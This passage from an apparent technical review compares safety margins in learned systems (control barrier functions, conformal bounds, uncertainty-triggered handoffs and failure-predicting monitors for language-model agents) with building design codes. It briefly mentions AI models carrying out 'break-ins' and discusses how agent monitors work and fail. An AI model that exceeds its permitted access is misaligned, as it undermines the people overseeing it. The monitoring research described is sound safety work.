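Cosner, Singletary and colleagues tested this in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021), using a real Segway driving at 1 metre a second towards a boundary 2 metres away. They used motion capture to measure the errors in its camera-based position estimate, and set E to 0.4 metres. With the ordinary filter, the estimated position stayed inside the boundary but the Segway crossed it. With the tightened filter, both stayed inside.

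If E is too small, the guarantee fails and the filter does not detect the failure. For example, with E = 4 cm and a real error of 6 cm, the tabletop robot drives towards a point 2 cm past the edge. If E is too large, there may be no command that satisfies the rule. The practical version by Dean and colleagues then relaxes the rule at a penalty, so the robot can still act, but the proof no longer applies.

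Conformal prediction can supply the bound. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) calculates it from the largest error in each of a set of complete runs. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) similarly bounds model error by comparing predicted paths with real ones. For agents that choose from a list of actions, *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) permits an action only if it is allowed in every state in the conformal set.

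*ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) lets the bound on perception error grow with the perception network's uncertainty. The bound is the uncertainty of each new reading multiplied by the largest ratio of error to uncertainty found on held-out data. Yun and Azizan trained a simulated car's perception network on small round obstacles and tested it on much larger squares, triangles and stars.

| Filter | Reached goal | Got stuck | Collided |
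|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for error | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Allowance from one network's uncertainty | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Allowance from an ensemble's disagreement | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

The ensemble detected the unfamiliar shapes slightly better, but its members' disagreement rose so much that the car usually stopped permanently. The single network's bound worked better, but it covered the true distance only about 21 percent of the time, so correct bounds can't explain the absence of collisions. Perhaps many of the errors were in harmless directions.

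The size of the margin also depended on how many held-out cases with unusual uncertainty Yun and Azizan discarded before calculating the ratio. When they kept nearly all of them, the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 96 to 28 percent.

In the second experiment, a simulated four-legged robot with no allowance for error collided in 2 percent of clear runs and 97 percent of foggy ones. The foggy runs also used a new obstacle shape. With either allowance, the robot never collided, but it had no goal to reach, so standing still would have scored perfectly. Neither experiment included a fixed margin for comparison, so they don't show that adapting the margin was necessary.

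### Handing a step to a stronger model

In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) apply an uncertainty threshold to language model agents. A small, cheap model proposes each action, and a larger model takes over the step if the small model's uncertainty is above the threshold. Their best uncertainty measure is the average negative log probability that the small model gave to each word or word fragment in the proposed action. They used 100 practice runs to set the threshold so that the agent would call the larger model about five times per run.

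This threshold is chosen to limit how often the agent calls for help. The agent still asks for more help when it is more uncertain, but the threshold isn't based on an acceptable failure rate.

On simulated household tasks, the small model Qwen3-80B succeeded about 68 percent of the time alone and 81 percent when GPT-5.2 took over at uncertain steps. GPT-5.2 alone scored 78 percent. Calling it at random steps gave 77 percent, so most of the gain came from having a stronger model take some of the steps rather than from choosing those steps by uncertainty. The uncertainty-based calls also tended to come late in a run, when the small model was already in trouble.

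*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent's confidence can be accurate for each step and still be a poor guide to whether the whole task will succeed. Suppose each of ten steps is right 90 percent of the time. If errors are independent, all ten are right in about 35 percent of runs. If errors always occur together, the figure is 90 percent, and if no two ever occur in the same run, it is zero. In tests of four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over all stages also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task.

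### When a correct warning does harm

Even an accurate prediction of failure may not help the agent avoid it. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to monitor agents and predict failure. Given a random sample from a failing run and another from a successful run, the model assigned the higher risk to the failing run about 94 percent of the time. When the predicted risk passed 60 percent, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

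On a set of research questions, this lowered the success rate of an agent built on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64 percent to 38.5 percent at best. GLM-4.7's success rate was unchanged at best, and Qwen-3-8B lost at least 2 points. The interruptions rescued some failing runs but derailed others that would have succeeded. If p is the share of tasks that fail without interruptions, r the share of those that interruptions rescue, and d the share of successes that they ruin, the success rate changes by

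p·r − (1 − p)·d

In a pilot on 50 household tasks, the agent failed about 89 percent of the time without intervention (p). Intervening rescued 12 percent of the runs that would have failed (r) and spoiled 56 percent of those that would have succeeded (d). These rates predict a gain of 4.5 percentage points in the success rate, and the full test showed a gain of 2.8. With the same r and d, an agent that failed on only half of its tasks would lose 22 points. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a pilot before switching on any monitor.

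Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, examined why uncertainty is a poor trigger for help. They replayed 1,864 agent runs, giving one of four kinds of help after each step except the last and letting each run continue to the end. This produced about 82,000 outcomes. Uncertainty identified failing runs moderately well but was poor at identifying the step where help would work. For one kind of help, the best uncertainty measure's ranking of steps had a median correlation of only 0.15 with the actual benefit of helping at each step.

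They also retested ReDAct's trigger in 12 settings. It raised scores by less than 2 points in nine, by 12 and 17 points in two, and lowered them in one. Their own monitor, which learned from the replays where help had worked, improved scores in all 12 settings, by 7.8 points on average. It also kept to a limit on the share of successful runs it could disturb. That limit is a stated target for harm done by the monitor, not for failures by the agent.

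### How these methods compare with a design code

| | Design codes | Learned systems |
|---|---|---|
| Stated target | Reliability index, often stricter where failure would be worse | Failure rate in conformal methods; a budget for calls or interruptions in some agents |
| Model of errors | Distributions fitted to data on loads and materials | Ranked errors from held-out cases, or the largest error measured |
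| Factor that grows with variability | Yes | In some methods, if the uncertainty estimate is good |
| Tested components | Standard tests on samples of each material | Tests of individual perception systems |
| Revision after failures | Committees revise a shared code | Each developer changes its own system |

Learned systems can now have a stated reliability target, a model of errors and a safety factor that grows with variability, though few have all three. Their targets are much looser than those for buildings. KnowNo's tests allowed failure in 15 or 25 percent of tasks, and its kitchen tests used the 15 percent limit both for throwing away an apple and for putting a bowl in a microwave. A code like those for buildings would require higher reliability for the microwave task, because a mistake there could start a fire.

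Component tests are only partly available for learned policies. Cosner and colleagues could measure the Segway's camera error because its controller used a separate estimate of position. A policy that turns images directly into movements may have no such estimate, so a developer would have to add one. A laboratory can test timber before anyone designs the building, but a perception network's error depends heavily on the scene, so its error in an empty corridor is a poor guide to its error in a crowded street.

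Developers rarely revise safety margins together. Tesla's update after a fatal crash and Anthropic's training experiment after its models' break-ins did not set a margin for other developers. Retraining can also change the errors a system makes, and calibration data collected before the change then no longer apply.

The comparison with codes is weakest where the policy affects the situations it meets. Making a beam stronger doesn't bring more snow, but more drivers may cut in front of a car that leaves a longer gap. The car then has to estimate the distance to vehicles that appear suddenly at close range, which may have been rare in the held-out cases. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes this problem for a controller calibrated without a margin and then run with one. Other road users react to the new behaviour, so the errors measured during calibration no longer represent those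 that occur with the margin. Recalibrating on new data changes the margin, and their behaviour changes again. The paper looks for a margin that remains correct after others have reacted to it. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) adjusts the policy in rounds while allowing for the shift.

Language agents have the same problem. Piatrashyn and colleagues set their threshold using runs in which the small model acted alone. Once the large model takes over some steps, the small model then faces different situations, and its uncertainty changes. The effect was slight in their tests, and they suggest recalibrating with the large model switched on.

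A developer can set a margin that allows for a limited shift in the distribution of the policy's errors. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies a theorem that the loss of protection depends only on the size of that shift. If the shift changes no probability by more than 5 percentage points, a margin calibrated for 5 percent failures still keeps them below 10 percent. But the size of the shift is hard to know in advance. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists road visibility, traffic density and social norms among the causes. To set a margin for fog, a developer therefore needs held-out cases recorded in fog while the car was already keeping that margin.
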